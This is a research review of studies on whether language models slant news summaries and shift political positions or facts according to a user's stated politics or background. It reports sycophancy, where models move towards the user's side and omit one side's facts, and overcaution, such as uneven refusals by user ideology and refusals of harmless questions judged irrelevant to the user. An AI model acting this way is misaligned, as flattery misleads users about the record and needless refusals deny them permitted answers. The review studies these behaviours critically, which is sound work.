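Newer models can produce much more distinct versions. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy and colleagues had nine models each summarise the same 1,000 articles in four ways. The prompt included three worked examples of left, centrist and right framing. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine models, then labelled every summary as left, centre or right. The table gives the share of summaries from the five commercial models that received the intended label.

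| Model | Left-leaning summaries judged left | Right-leaning summaries judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 32.4% |

The four smaller open-weight models did far worse on the right-leaning summaries, of which only 7% to 17% were judged to lean right. When a summary missed its target, Gemini usually labelled it as centrist and rarely as leaning the opposite way. Kennedy and colleagues suggested that safety training may push models towards cautious, centrist language and that Grok may be less restrained, but they tested neither idea.

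All the commercial models were better at writing left-leaning summaries than right-leaning ones, but a judge that misplaced the political centre could produce the same pattern. The ranking of the models is more reliable, although Gemini may have judged its own summaries unusually generously or harshly.

The study also tested whether the models' writing matched their ability to recognise slant. The models labelled 12,000 other news articles, divided equally between left, centre and right according to AllSides, an organisation that rates the political bias of news sources. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, agreeing with the AllSides label 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The commercial models labelled too many articles centrist, just as they tended to write summaries that were too centrist.

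A model's skill at writing with a slant did not predict its skill at labelling slanted articles. Grok 4 was the most effective at writing with a slant in both directions, yet it labelled articles less accurately than Claude or GPT-5 did. Ministral 3 labelled articles no better than chance, but Gemini judged 72% of Ministral's left-leaning summaries to be left-leaning. A newsroom therefore shouldn't assume that a model that can write a slanted version can also reliably detect one.

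The prompt for a "faithful" summary asked the models to preserve the article's perspective. For the commercial models, 41% to 44% of these summaries received the same label as the source article. Gemini, which judged the summaries, agreed with the AllSides labels on only about 47% of full articles, so the low match rate may reflect the judge and the labels more than a loss of slant in the summaries.

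Human readers can also recognise a requested point of view. For *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy and colleagues had seven models write socialist, capitalist and neutral articles from economic headlines. They masked revealing terms such as "socialism" and asked ten people to identify the perspective of 500 articles. The readers' majority answer matched the requested perspective for 75% of the articles overall, from 63% of Gemma's to 87% of Phi's.

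Asking a model to write from a particular point of view does not necessarily make its account less accurate. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had models write encyclopedia articles from memory as a left-leaning, scientifically neutral or conservative editor. GPT-5-mini's left-leaning article on the Malay people, written for a collection on Dutch colonisation, contained 13 words from a list of left-associated terms, while the neutral one contained two. Across the collection, left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" more often, while conservative ones discussed development more.

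Yet the share of checkable claims that were correct differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points between editors. Saeed and Razniewski did not measure omissions, so the articles may still have included different facts. A word list can also be a rough measure of political leaning, since the 13 "left" words include "kinship" and "rulers".

### Headlines about one false claim

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) came unusually close to a single-event design. In a presidential debate on September 10, 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets, and the moderators corrected him. The researchers collected 14 news reports from September 10 to 12, each from a different outlet, including Fox News, Reuters, the Columbus Dispatch, Russia Today and the Haitian Times. Five models then wrote headlines for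 all 14 reports.

Each model received 12 versions of the prompt, which varied in whether they asked for Associated Press style, whether they asked for a summary, and whether they described the headline as "clear, unbiased", as "factual, informative" or not at all. None named a reader or a political side, so the study tested default headlines under slightly different wording. The outlets had different audiences, including local residents and the Haitian diaspora, but their articles also differed. Adding "for readers in Springfield" or "for Haitian Americans" to the same prompts would have tested how the models tailor headlines about one event when asked to.

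Of the headlines, 53.3% stated that the claim was false, and another 28.2% cast doubt on it less directly. The remaining 18.5% contained no correction, and this share ranged from 12.8% for GPT-4o to 24.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. Not all of these uncorrected headlines spread the claim. One was about the mayor and growing Haitian population of Findlay, another Ohio city, and did not mention pets. The researchers also classified the headlines by keywords, a method that agreed with human labels 78.6% of the time, so small differences between models are not reliable.

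The models mostly kept the political slant of the human-written headlines. Slant scores for the two were strongly correlated (0.758), and the models made the slant significantly stronger in only 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. But all five models put more emphasis on ethnicity, mentioning it 58 to 69 percentage points more often than the original headlines did. Only two of the 14 originals called the people Haitian, while most used "immigrants" or "migrants".

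Raman and colleagues warned that leaving out "Haitian" can hide the claim's racial targeting, but that repeating the word can strengthen the association between Haitians and the rumour. An experiment that only compared a model's headlines for two audiences could miss this change, because it would probably appear in both.

### More and less engaging versions

A request that doesn't mention politics can also change an article's slant. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 13,508 New York Times articles from 2019 to 2021 and asked for a more engaging and a less engaging version of each. The same model scored all the texts from 1 to 10 for engagement and for polarisation (how politically divisive they were).

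| Version | Mean engagement | Mean polarisation | Median polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More engaging | 8.99 | 5.89 | 7 |
| Original | 7.68 | 5.53 | 6 |
| Less engaging | 3.10 | 3.09 | 3 |

The median overstates the increase in polarisation, since the mean rose by only 0.36 points. The less engaging versions changed much more, perhaps because the original articles already scored highly for engagement. Cheng and colleagues treated a higher polarisation score as a stronger slant to the left because the newspaper's articles ranged from neutral to left-leaning.

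GPT-4o-mini both wrote and scored the new versions, which might have inflated the link between engagement and polarisation. But its polarisation scores correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of about 1,000 articles, and the human raters also tended to score more engaging articles as more polarising.

The researchers trained an open model, Llama 3 8B, on examples that rewarded engaging writing while limiting polarisation. The trained model made articles more engaging without a significant increase in slant. None of the prompts named a reader, but an editor who asks for a livelier version for teenagers might get a more partisan one by accident.

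Summary features in web browsers change the news in the opposite direction. Xia, Batorski and colleagues tested Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet on 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets, five each from the left, centre and right (*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, 2026). They opened each article, used the browser's standard summary function and started a new conversation every time. The browsers therefore produced 41,331 default summaries, with no request for a viewpoint and no earlier conversation from which a model could infer who the reader was.

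On average, the source article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something that the article neither supported nor contradicted. The researchers examined 90 summaries closely and found that most problems came from imprecise wording or from added background, which was usually correct. Edge was the most accurate (88.3%) and Chrome the least (76.6%). Accuracy hardly depended on whether the outlet leaned left or right.

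The summaries were also less slanted than the articles. GPT-5.2, which the researchers used as a judge, found less ideological bias in the summaries of 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones. Of the neutral articles, 94.7% received neutral summaries. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56.1% also got a less angry summary, and 78.0% of the most engaging articles got a less engaging one. This fits what Cheng and colleagues found when they asked for duller versions, although a browser summary is also much shorter than a rewritten article.

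The browsers reduced bias unevenly. They softened 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 34.9% and 33.3%. Edge reduced the bias of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet did so at about the same rate for both sides.

Xia and colleagues thought the asymmetry might come from how articles express support or hostility rather than from bias in the models. For example, a summary can drop a journalist's praise for a politician more easily than it can drop the scandal the story is about. The judge is another source of uncertainty. It agreed with a human annotator on ideological bias in 80% of cases, but the check covered only 25 articles and their 75 summaries.

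The sample also omits some of the most partisan news, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise pages from Breitbart and ZeroHedge, which the researchers had planned to include. Regular readers of those sites would have had no default summary to compare with other readers' summaries.

### Whether the default account is neutral

Researchers often treat the default account as neutral only because the prompt names no side. Vijay and colleagues called their default summaries "neutral" before testing whether they were. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, the "neutral" articles were whatever the models wrote when asked to write about a topic.

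Studies that check this assumption disagree on which way default accounts lean. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles to combine into a summary. If the summaries had reflected this balance, about a third would have been centrist, but only 4% to 22% were. The smaller Qwen2.5 models produced left-leaning summaries 44% to 54% of the time, while summaries from the larger Gemma 3 models shifted to the right.

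In *Left, Right, or Center?*, by contrast, the models most often failed by being too centrist. The studies used different models, tasks and scoring methods, any of which could explain the disagreement. Pastorino and Moosavi found framing in about half of the human-written summaries of political news, so those summaries are not a neutral standard either.

A default account also depends heavily on its source. In the browser study, about seven in ten summaries of slanted articles were at least as slanted as the original. In Comet, the number of right-leaning texts barely changed, from 2,477 articles to 2,469 summaries. Default summaries of a Fox News report and a Guardian report on the same debate could therefore lean in opposite directions. When a chatbot searches the web, its default account may likewise depend on which reports the search returns.

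The wording of the request also matters. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. A classifier placed each neutral passage on a line between the same model's supporting and opposing passages. Differences among the ten neutral passages that a model wrote on the same topic in the same language accounted for 88% of the variation in position.

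The result was the same when the researchers turned random sampling off, so random variation in the models' output did not explain it. But the ten prompts differed in genre, wording and the aspect of the topic they asked about, and the classifier's scores for single passages were noisy. The 88% is therefore higher than a change of wording alone would produce. Even so, one neutral passage was a poor guide to a model's neutral position.

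A default account may also lean towards whatever the request proposes. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on neutrally worded issues from the Swedish election. GPT usually wrote balanced texts, which made up the majority of its texts on 77 issues. But most of Grok's texts gave only supporting arguments on 50 issues, and most of DeepSeek's did so on 38. No model mainly opposed any of the proposals. The proposals pointed in different political directions, so the tendency to support them was not a lean to the left or right. The choice and wording of the issues may explain some of this tendency.

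Researchers can still use the default account as a baseline, because it shows what a model writes without any information about the reader. But they cannot assume that a version further from the default is less fair. For example, a chatbot's default report of the Port Ellery strike might give the company's cost figure, the arrests and the rejected pay rise, but omit the plan to cut night crews. A version for union members that adds the plan would be further from the default but closer to the full record.

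A default account that leans toward one side can also make a model seem to adapt more to one group than another. If the default already resembles the union's version, the importers' version will look more heavily tailored, even if both are equally far from a balanced account. The results of Vijay and colleagues are ambiguous for the same reason.

Comparing the two tailored versions directly avoids the problem, but it shows only how much they differ. To judge which one is slanted, a researcher needs a reference that does not come from the model, such as a list of facts compiled beforehand or an expert-written summary like those used in *NeuS*.

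## Experiments that state the user's politics

To test whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics without being asked, researchers repeat the same question and change only what the prompt says about those politics. For example, the user might mention being a Republican before asking about a senator. If the answers differ consistently, the model is tailoring them. In most of these experiments, researchers ask for a view on a policy. In a few, they ask the model to describe a person or a public debate, or to comment on an event, which is closer to news.

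### Descriptions of politicians and news outlets

*Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* (Lazovich, 2023) describes an early test of ChatGPT-3.5, which is now many generations old. Lazovich put "The user is a Democrat" or "The user is a Republican" into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Each question was "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of nine presidential candidates, 101 senators from the 2019 Senate or 39 news outlets with a political rating from AllSides. The model answered each question 100 times for each kind of user.

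A sentiment classifier then scored how positive each answer was. For almost every presidential candidate, the average answer was more positive when the user belonged to the candidate's party. Answers about senators showed the same pattern. Answers about right-leaning outlets were much more positive for Republican users, while those about left-leaning outlets were only somewhat more positive for Democratic users. Answers about centrist outlets showed no significant difference.

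In a second test, Lazovich described users on a five-step scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative". Answers about a senator were less positive the further the senator's politics were from the user's, and the drop was larger when the senator was to the user's right. Answers about news outlets followed the same pattern.

Lazovich also printed the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for three of the names. The description of Donald Trump for a Republican listed his priorities as president and left out his two impeachments by the House. The one for a Democrat included the impeachments and described him as often making false statements. For Cindy Hyde-Smith, a Republican senator from Mississippi, only the answer for a Democrat included her remark that she would attend a public hanging if a supporter invited her. The answer for a Republican covered her work on agriculture and veterans'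 affairs.

Lazovich described these differences as "clear filtering of factual information", but the examples are weak evidence for that. Each pair contains the two answers, out of 200, with the most extreme sentiment scores. Answers that mention an impeachment tend to score as more negative, so choosing by sentiment tends to pick one answer with the impeachments and one without. The same pair could have appeared even if 60 of the 100 answers for Republicans and 65 of the 100 for Democrats had mentioned the impeachments. A count of how often each fact appeared would have shown whether the facts were filtered. The experiment also had no condition without stated politics, so it can't show whether the Republican's description, the Democrat's or both differed from the default.

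### Answers during the 2024 election

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues asked 12 models questions about the election almost every day from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions, each in 22 versions, for a total of more than 12,000 prompts. Some versions began with a statement about the user, such as "I am a Democrat", "I am a Republican" or "I am Hispanic". They collected over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*.

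The researchers compared the answers by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. They reported results for six models without web access. When only the user's stated identity changed, a model's answers to the same question differed by about 0.08 on average. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers changed the most on every type of question, and GPT-4's usually changed the least. GPT-4o's answers changed little for most identities but strongly for party. Its answers to Democrats and Republicans differed from each other and from its answers to all other users. Most models' answers changed more on questions about the candidates than on questions about how the election worked, which have settled answers.

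Cosine distance doesn't measure political direction, so these figures can't show whether Republicans got more Republican answers. Some of the distance is also due to chance, because the models' answers fluctuated from day to day even with random sampling turned off. Gemini 1.0 Pro was among the less stable models, which may explain part of its high score.

In one example, Cen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the importance of healthcare as a political issue and the debate around it. Its answers to a Democrat and a Republican both discussed the Affordable Care Act, drug prices and coverage for pre-existing conditions. The Democrat's answer also listed universal coverage and Medicare for All. The Republican's began with Republican priorities and went on to health savings accounts, insurance sales across state lines and care in rural areas. The researchers judged the content similar,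 with differences mainly in order, emphasis and wording.

These are differences in emphasis framing, and neither answer takes a side in the debate it describes. But this is one hand-picked example, and both answers stop mid-sentence because the researchers capped their length. A topic missing from one might have appeared if that answer had been longer.

### How far stated politics move a model's position

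*Framing the Narrative* tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, using a set of prompts called POLI-SHIFT. The topics included abortion, climate policy and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. Some topics applied to only one or two of the countries, so there were 23 combinations of topic and country.

In one part of the study, the researchers took questions from national election surveys and put a short biography of the user before each. One described a liberal Black man in his 40s with a secondary education. They created 2,700 of these biographies by varying politics, race, gender, age and education. The models answered on a five-point scale, and eight of them gave enough usable answers to analyse. The table shows how far each model's answers moved from those it gave users described as politically neutral. Positive numbers mean movement towards the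 side the researchers coded as "pro" on each issue, broadly the liberal one.

| Model | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | −0.24 | +0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.63 | +0.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.57 | +0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.61 | +0.51 |
| Mistral Large | −0.26 | +0.71 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | −0.60 | +0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.16 | +0.46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.17 | +0.51 |

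The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.83 to 1.48 points in the six open-weight models. It was smaller but still clear in the two closed models, at 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. One point separates a neutral answer from mild agreement. Stated ideology affected stance far more than race, gender, age or education did, although those may still affect which facts a user gets.

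The user's politics also affected whether the models answered. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 25.5% of the questions from conservative users, 16.2% of those from liberals and 11.9% of those from neutral users. Llama 4 Scout declined 13.5% for conservatives and 3.1% for liberals. An average of the answers leaves out this difference in refusals, which also makes the result for Claude Haiku 5.5 less certain. The gap was still 0.58 on the questions that it answered for both kinds of user, but it would have disappeared if every missing answer had gone the other way.

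Two other studies found that models changed their answers more for conservatives than for liberals. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) compared six models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of real Democrats and Republicans. When given no information about the user, the models were closer to the Democrats on 70% to 77% of the 500 most partisan questions. Starting each question with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" lowered that share to between 14% and 43%. The equivalent sentence for a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85% and 93%. On the study's main measure, which compares whole distributions of answers, the shift was eight times as large for the conservative as for the progressive.

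When the user claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, the share moved by no more than five percentage points, so adding an introduction did not in itself cause the shift. Chance does not explain the shift either, because the models mostly gave the same answer when asked the same question again.

In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Brazilian politics. They asked 21 models how far they agreed with each statement in 56 opposing pairs. They described the user as left-wing, as right-wing or not at all. With no description, all but one of the models leaned left. Every model moved right for a right-wing user, and most ended up on the right. Most also moved further for right-wing users than for left-wing ones. The shifts were largest on the economy and security, and smaller on democratic institutions and corruption.

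A model that already gives the Democratic answer to three questions in four has little room to move left, which explains part of this imbalance. The choice of questions matters too. Soares and colleagues suggested that their right-wing statements may have been harder for the models to endorse, which would have left the models more room to move towards agreeing with them. In the POLI-SHIFT results, though, six of the eight models moved further for liberals than for conservatives. The three studies therefore don't support a general claim that models accommodate conservatives more, but in all three, models moved towards the user's stated side.

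### Loaded words and premises

POLI-SHIFT also tests word choice, with pairs of questions that differ only in politically loaded terms. One question asks whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion". The other version replaces those words with "the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation". The models answered on the five-point scale and also in up to 50 words of their own, and three AI judges placed the written answers on the same scale.

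Using one side's words moved the models' stance towards that side by 0.74 points, averaged over all ten models and both formats. The effect was largest for Gaza (1.10) and gun control (1.01) and smallest for immigration (0.28), and it was nearly the same in all three countries. The wording reversed which side the model took in 16.9% of pairs among open-weight models and 4.2% among closed models. Nearly all the closed-model reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which reversed in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in fewer than 1%.

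Chance could produce some reversals, but it should produce about as many in each direction. In the free-text answers, 7.2% of pairs reversed towards the side the words suggested and only 0.3% reversed the other way. The exact rate is less certain because it depends on the scorer. For the open-weight models, it ranged from 7.8% with one AI judge to 20.5% with another.

*Framing the Narrative* also tested questions that take one side's claims for granted, such as "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" The opposing question asked how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits. These premises moved the models' stance by an average of 1.14 points, more than loaded words did. Mistral Large's stance moved the most, by 2.21 points in its free-text answers.

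The larger number is weaker evidence of tailoring, though, because the two premises make the questions different, and failing to challenge a premise is not the same as changing position. In the multiple-choice version, models had to agree or disagree with separate statements from each side, so a model that agreed with everything would have appeared to change its position. Agreement with both sides accounted for 38% of the measured effect among open-weight models.

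Even loaded words change the question slightly, since "unprovoked" implies something about who caused the war. The biographies are the cleanest of the three tests because they leave the survey question unchanged.

### Comments on the same event

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* comes closer to testing models on a fixed news event. It used GPT-4.1 to write 450 short news items, each with evidence for both political sides. In one, investment in new renewable energy projects rose by 22% after stricter air-quality standards, while manufacturers' compliance costs rose by 12%. Thirteen models then commented on every item in up to 200 words.

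The news item stayed the same while the information about the user changed. In one condition, the model received none. In another, it received a description of one of nine American political groups, such as "Committed Conservatives". In a third, it received a first-person opinion about the news with no sign of who had written it. In a fourth, it received both a description and an opinion.

Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). All 13 models shifted their comments towards the politics of the group described. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 shifted the most, by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B shifted less, with total ranges of 4.0 and 4.6 points.

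The judges also marked comments that gave one side's facts or arguments and left out the other's:

| Information about the user | Comments that left out one side |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Political group | 20% |
| Opinion | 28% |
| Both | 39% |

For the item about air-quality standards, such a comment might mention the compliance costs but omit the investment. This is some of the best evidence that a user's politics can affect which facts a model includes, as well as which side it takes. In the group condition, the user had expressed no view of the news item, so the model could not simply have repeated the user's view.

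But the prompt asked each model to "provide an opinion on the given news article", and people who write opinion pieces often select facts that support their case. A request for a neutral report might produce fewer omissions. The prompt also described the user's background and called the comment an analysis for that user, which comes close to asking the model to tailor it. The descriptions were detailed, and the one for "Faith and Flag Conservatives" mentioned their support for Donald Trump and reliance on Fox News. A user who only says "I'm conservative" gives a model much less information.

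The omission rates are based on the judges' overall impression of each comment. The researchers compared the judges' labels of political stance with people's, but did not report a separate check of the omission labels. Since each item contains only a few facts, counting how often each fact appeared would give stronger evidence.

### Why stated politics change the answer

Researchers often describe these shifts as sycophancy, or agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy or consistency. The term describes the behaviour but does not explain it. A disputed policy may have no correct answer to compare with, so the evidence of sycophancy is that the model supports a measure when one user asks and opposes it when another does.

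One possible cause is the way language models learn to predict text. In their training text, conservative arguments probably appear more often after a speaker has identified as conservative, and "Kiev regime" probably appears more often in writing that opposes aid to Ukraine. A model that has learned these associations will continue a prompt differently when the prompt contains either cue, even if nothing in its training rewarded agreeing with the user. *Framing the Narrative* notes that the effect of loaded words fits this explanation, but its experiments can't separate the possible causes.

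In some results on news comments, models also followed what is typical of a user's group over what the user had argued. When a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. A model that had simply learned to agree with users should have moved to the left.

The other common explanation is preference training. After a model learns to predict text, developers collect judgments about which of two answers is better and train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that raters tend to prefer answers they agree with, so this training can reward agreement. Much of the direct evidence is older. *Framing the Narrative* cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, which found evidence that training on human feedback can make models agree with users more. It also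 cites work by Wei and colleagues, who found that agreement increased with model size and with instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. Their tests included political questions from users described as liberal or conservative.

The newer studies mostly compare finished models, which differ in many ways at once. Soares and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and how far it shifted. They suggested that differences in later training might matter more, but did not test this. A better test would follow a single model through its training and measure the effect of the user's stated politics at each stage.

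Törnberg and Schimmel asked each model which answer the user wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions, and then asked for the model's own answer. When given no information about the user, the models predicted 75% of the time that the user wanted the answer typical of Democrats. This rose to 87% for a progressive Democrat and fell to 19% for a conservative Republican. In a separate test, the models described who was probably asking, and 94% of the descriptions named a researcher, pollster or academic.

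Törnberg and Schimmel concluded that a model's default answers may already be partly tailored to one audience, an academic whom the model assumes to be left-leaning. The models' predictions of what the user wants match the way their answers shift. But the researchers acknowledge that these predictions may not reflect what produces the answers. A model that had only learned which opinions go with which groups could make the same predictions.

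A third possible explanation is that the models took the prompt's wording, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes but doubt that it explains everything. They point out that the further left a model started, the further right it tended to move (a correlation of 0.80), whereas a model following instructions from a committed position should have resisted.

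That argument is not convincing. If the sentence made every model answer like a typical Republican, those that started furthest left would also have moved the furthest. The correlation also rests on only six models. The POLI-SHIFT biographies are better evidence against the third explanation, because the models still shifted even though the biographies mention politics as one detail among several and never ask for the model's view "as" anyone.

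These causes can operate together, and their balance may differ between models. In the study of news comments, the models most affected by a user's political group tended to be the least affected by a stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Llama 3.3 70B followed stated opinions closely and groups much less. Kimi K2.5 responded strongly to groups but moved away from stated opinions, a shift that neither learned associations nor a reward for agreement easily explains. A test that uses only one kind of information about the user could therefore make a model look far more consistent than it is.

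### From a position to an account of an event

Evidence that a model changes its position when users state their politics does not show that it would also change its account of an event. News accounts often draw on published reports, and a model has less room to agree with the user about what happened than about who was right.

Results don't carry over reliably between two ways of measuring a model's position. In *Framing the Narrative*, the open-weight models' multiple-choice and free-text answers to matching questions fell on the same side only 70.6% of the time. Compared with multiple choice, loaded words had a smaller effect in free text for nine of the ten models, while loaded premises had a larger effect for eight. The biographies, which provide the cleanest evidence on stated politics, appeared only with multiple-choice questions. A one-point shift on the multiple-choice scale can't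 be converted into a number of missing facts.

The experiments closest to news suggest that models change their accounts somewhat according to the user's stated politics. ChatGPT-3.5 described politicians more favourably to users from the politicians' own party, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a Republican more detail about Republican health policy, and comments on a fixed news item more often left out one side when the prompt stated the user's politics. It is therefore reasonable to expect some difference in emphasis when a user states their politics and asks about a divisive event. It is not known how often a model would leave out an important fact, such as the arrests at Port Ellery.

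The effect may also be smaller in ordinary use, because few people tell a chatbot their party. Cen and colleagues put statements such as "I am a Democrat" before a question because they allow a clean comparison, not because they expected users to write this way. In most conversations, a model would have to infer the user's politics from weaker evidence, which other researchers have studied with simulated conversations.

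## Experiments that test whether users of different backgrounds get the same facts

Many people mention their job, a child, an illness or their first language to a chatbot, though few say which party they support. Researchers have tested whether these details change the facts a model gives. They have mostly used general knowledge and medical questions, where it is easier to decide in advance what a good answer contains, and have rarely used news.

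An answer can simplify the full record, omit part of it or contradict it, which are not equally serious. Suppose a ten-year-old asks why the Port Ellery dockworkers went on strike. "The company wanted fewer people to work at night" is a simplification, because it leaves out the exact crew sizes but keeps the reason. An account that covers the walkout, the arrests and the return to work but never mentions the crews has an omission, even though every sentence in it is true. "The company sacked the night crews" is an error. Checking each sentence against the record would reveal the error but not the omission.

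Whether a missing detail is a simplification or an omission depends on what the reader needs. Leaving out the crew sizes is fine for the ten-year-old, but not for a union member who has to vote on a compromise over them. A model can also refuse to answer, which at least shows the user that something is missing, but accuracy tests often count a refusal the same as a wrong answer.

### Five facts for 100 personas

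Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency AI*, tested whether a model gives different people different facts. They drew 100 personas at random from a set that Nvidia had generated to match US census data. Each prompt gave the persona's age and sex, described their life and work, and asked for five facts about a topic, with sources. They asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, about 15 topics, for a total of 28,500 queries.

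Each model's score was the average cosine similarity between its answers to different personas. Scores ranged from 0.7896 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.9065 for Grok 3, with a mean of 0.8656. Newer and larger models were not reliably more consistent, since Grok 3 scored higher than Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku higher than Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers used the mean as their benchmark, but an average of existing models can't show how much consistency is enough.

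The job market had by far the lowest score of any topic (0.7865), and G7 leaders had the highest (0.8953). The Israeli-Palestinian conflict (0.8608) and the Russia-Ukraine war (0.8665) were close to the mean. Banyas and colleagues suggested that models are less consistent on contested subjects where events move quickly.

We can't tell from the scores whether the personas had any effect, because the researchers did not compare repeated answers to the same persona or ask the questions without a persona. They also left random sampling at its default setting, so answers could vary by chance.

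Chance probably had a large effect, because the prompt asked for any five facts. If a model picked five at random from a pool of ten, two of its answers would share 2.5 facts on average. With a pool of 50, they would share 0.5, even if the same person had asked both times. This could explain the ranking of topics without any tailoring, since there are only a few basic facts about who leads the G7 countries but thousands of statistics about jobs. The models may also have given a nurse facts about nursing jobs and a truck driver facts about haulage, which would be reasonable.

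A second problem is that embeddings mix wording with content and give extra weight to the start of a text. The highest score across all models and topics was 0.9554, for Claude 3.5 Haiku on powerful militaries, where it opened every answer by saying that the United States has the most powerful military in the world.

Error messages probably caused some of the lowest scores. DeepSeek Chat V3 scored 0.6793 on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, but 13 of its 100 outputs were errors. Banyas and colleagues wrote that they had excluded failed queries, yet they reported 74,250 answer pairs for this model, which is the number possible with no exclusions. If the error messages were identical to each other and had no similarity to real answers, the other 87 answers had an average similarity of about 0.88, which is normal for this model. That correction alone would raise the topic's score from 0.8608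 to about 0.871, above the benchmark.

The study also found that 1,111 queries (3.9%) produced no valid answer on the first pass, and that 78.7% of these were about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. DeepSeek Chat V3 failed to answer for 83 of the 100 personas. Banyas and colleagues raised the possibility of censorship, but four more passes reduced the number of unanswered queries to 108, so most of the failures were not firm refusals. The researchers did not report whether some personas got fewer answers than others, so the results show that the topic affected whether models answered, but not that the user's background did.

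Some of the answers quoted in the paper differ in content. In answering one persona, Gemma 3 4B described older workers' participation in the labour force as rising steadily. In answering another, it described their participation as having fallen significantly during the Covid pandemic and recovering since. These accounts leave different impressions, but two answers to the same persona might have differed just as much.

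### Questions with one correct answer

Questions with one correct answer avoid part of this problem. Individual answers still vary by chance, but changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right should roughly cancel out. A clear drop in accuracy is therefore evidence that the description of the user had an effect.

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, put a short description of the user before questions from five existing tests, using up to 1,000 questions from each. They compared three conditions: no description, a description of someone likely to ask the question, and a description of a randomly chosen, unrelated person. They tested six models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows the models' accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions answered yes, no or maybe.

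| Model | No description | Likely asker | Random person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.0% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0% | 46.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |

A random description lowered every model's accuracy, and Claude 3 Sonnet lost 55% of its correct answers. On trivia questions, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 60.0%, while that of the other five models changed by at most slightly more than one percentage point. These figures probably understate the effect in a chatbot without special instructions, because the researchers had told the models to be objective. Without that instruction, a random description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by 22%, compared with 0.3%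 with it.

Many of the lost answers were refusals, not false statements. Akpinar and colleagues analysed 2,000 cases in which adding a random user description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model gave no answer, citing a lack of knowledge, though it had answered the same question without a description. In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. When the user was described as a professional swimmer from Colombia, one model refused to say who invented the hovercraft because the question did not seem related to swimming. A user would notice a refusal like this and know to look elsewhere.

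Describing how a user treats evidence could affect accuracy more than mentioning an unrelated job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 31.5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly with no description of the user, 16.0% when the user was described as a sceptic who demanded proof, and 14.5% when described as somebody who believed whatever they read. It was among the more robust models when the descriptions were random, so a test that used only random descriptions would have made it look more robust than it was.

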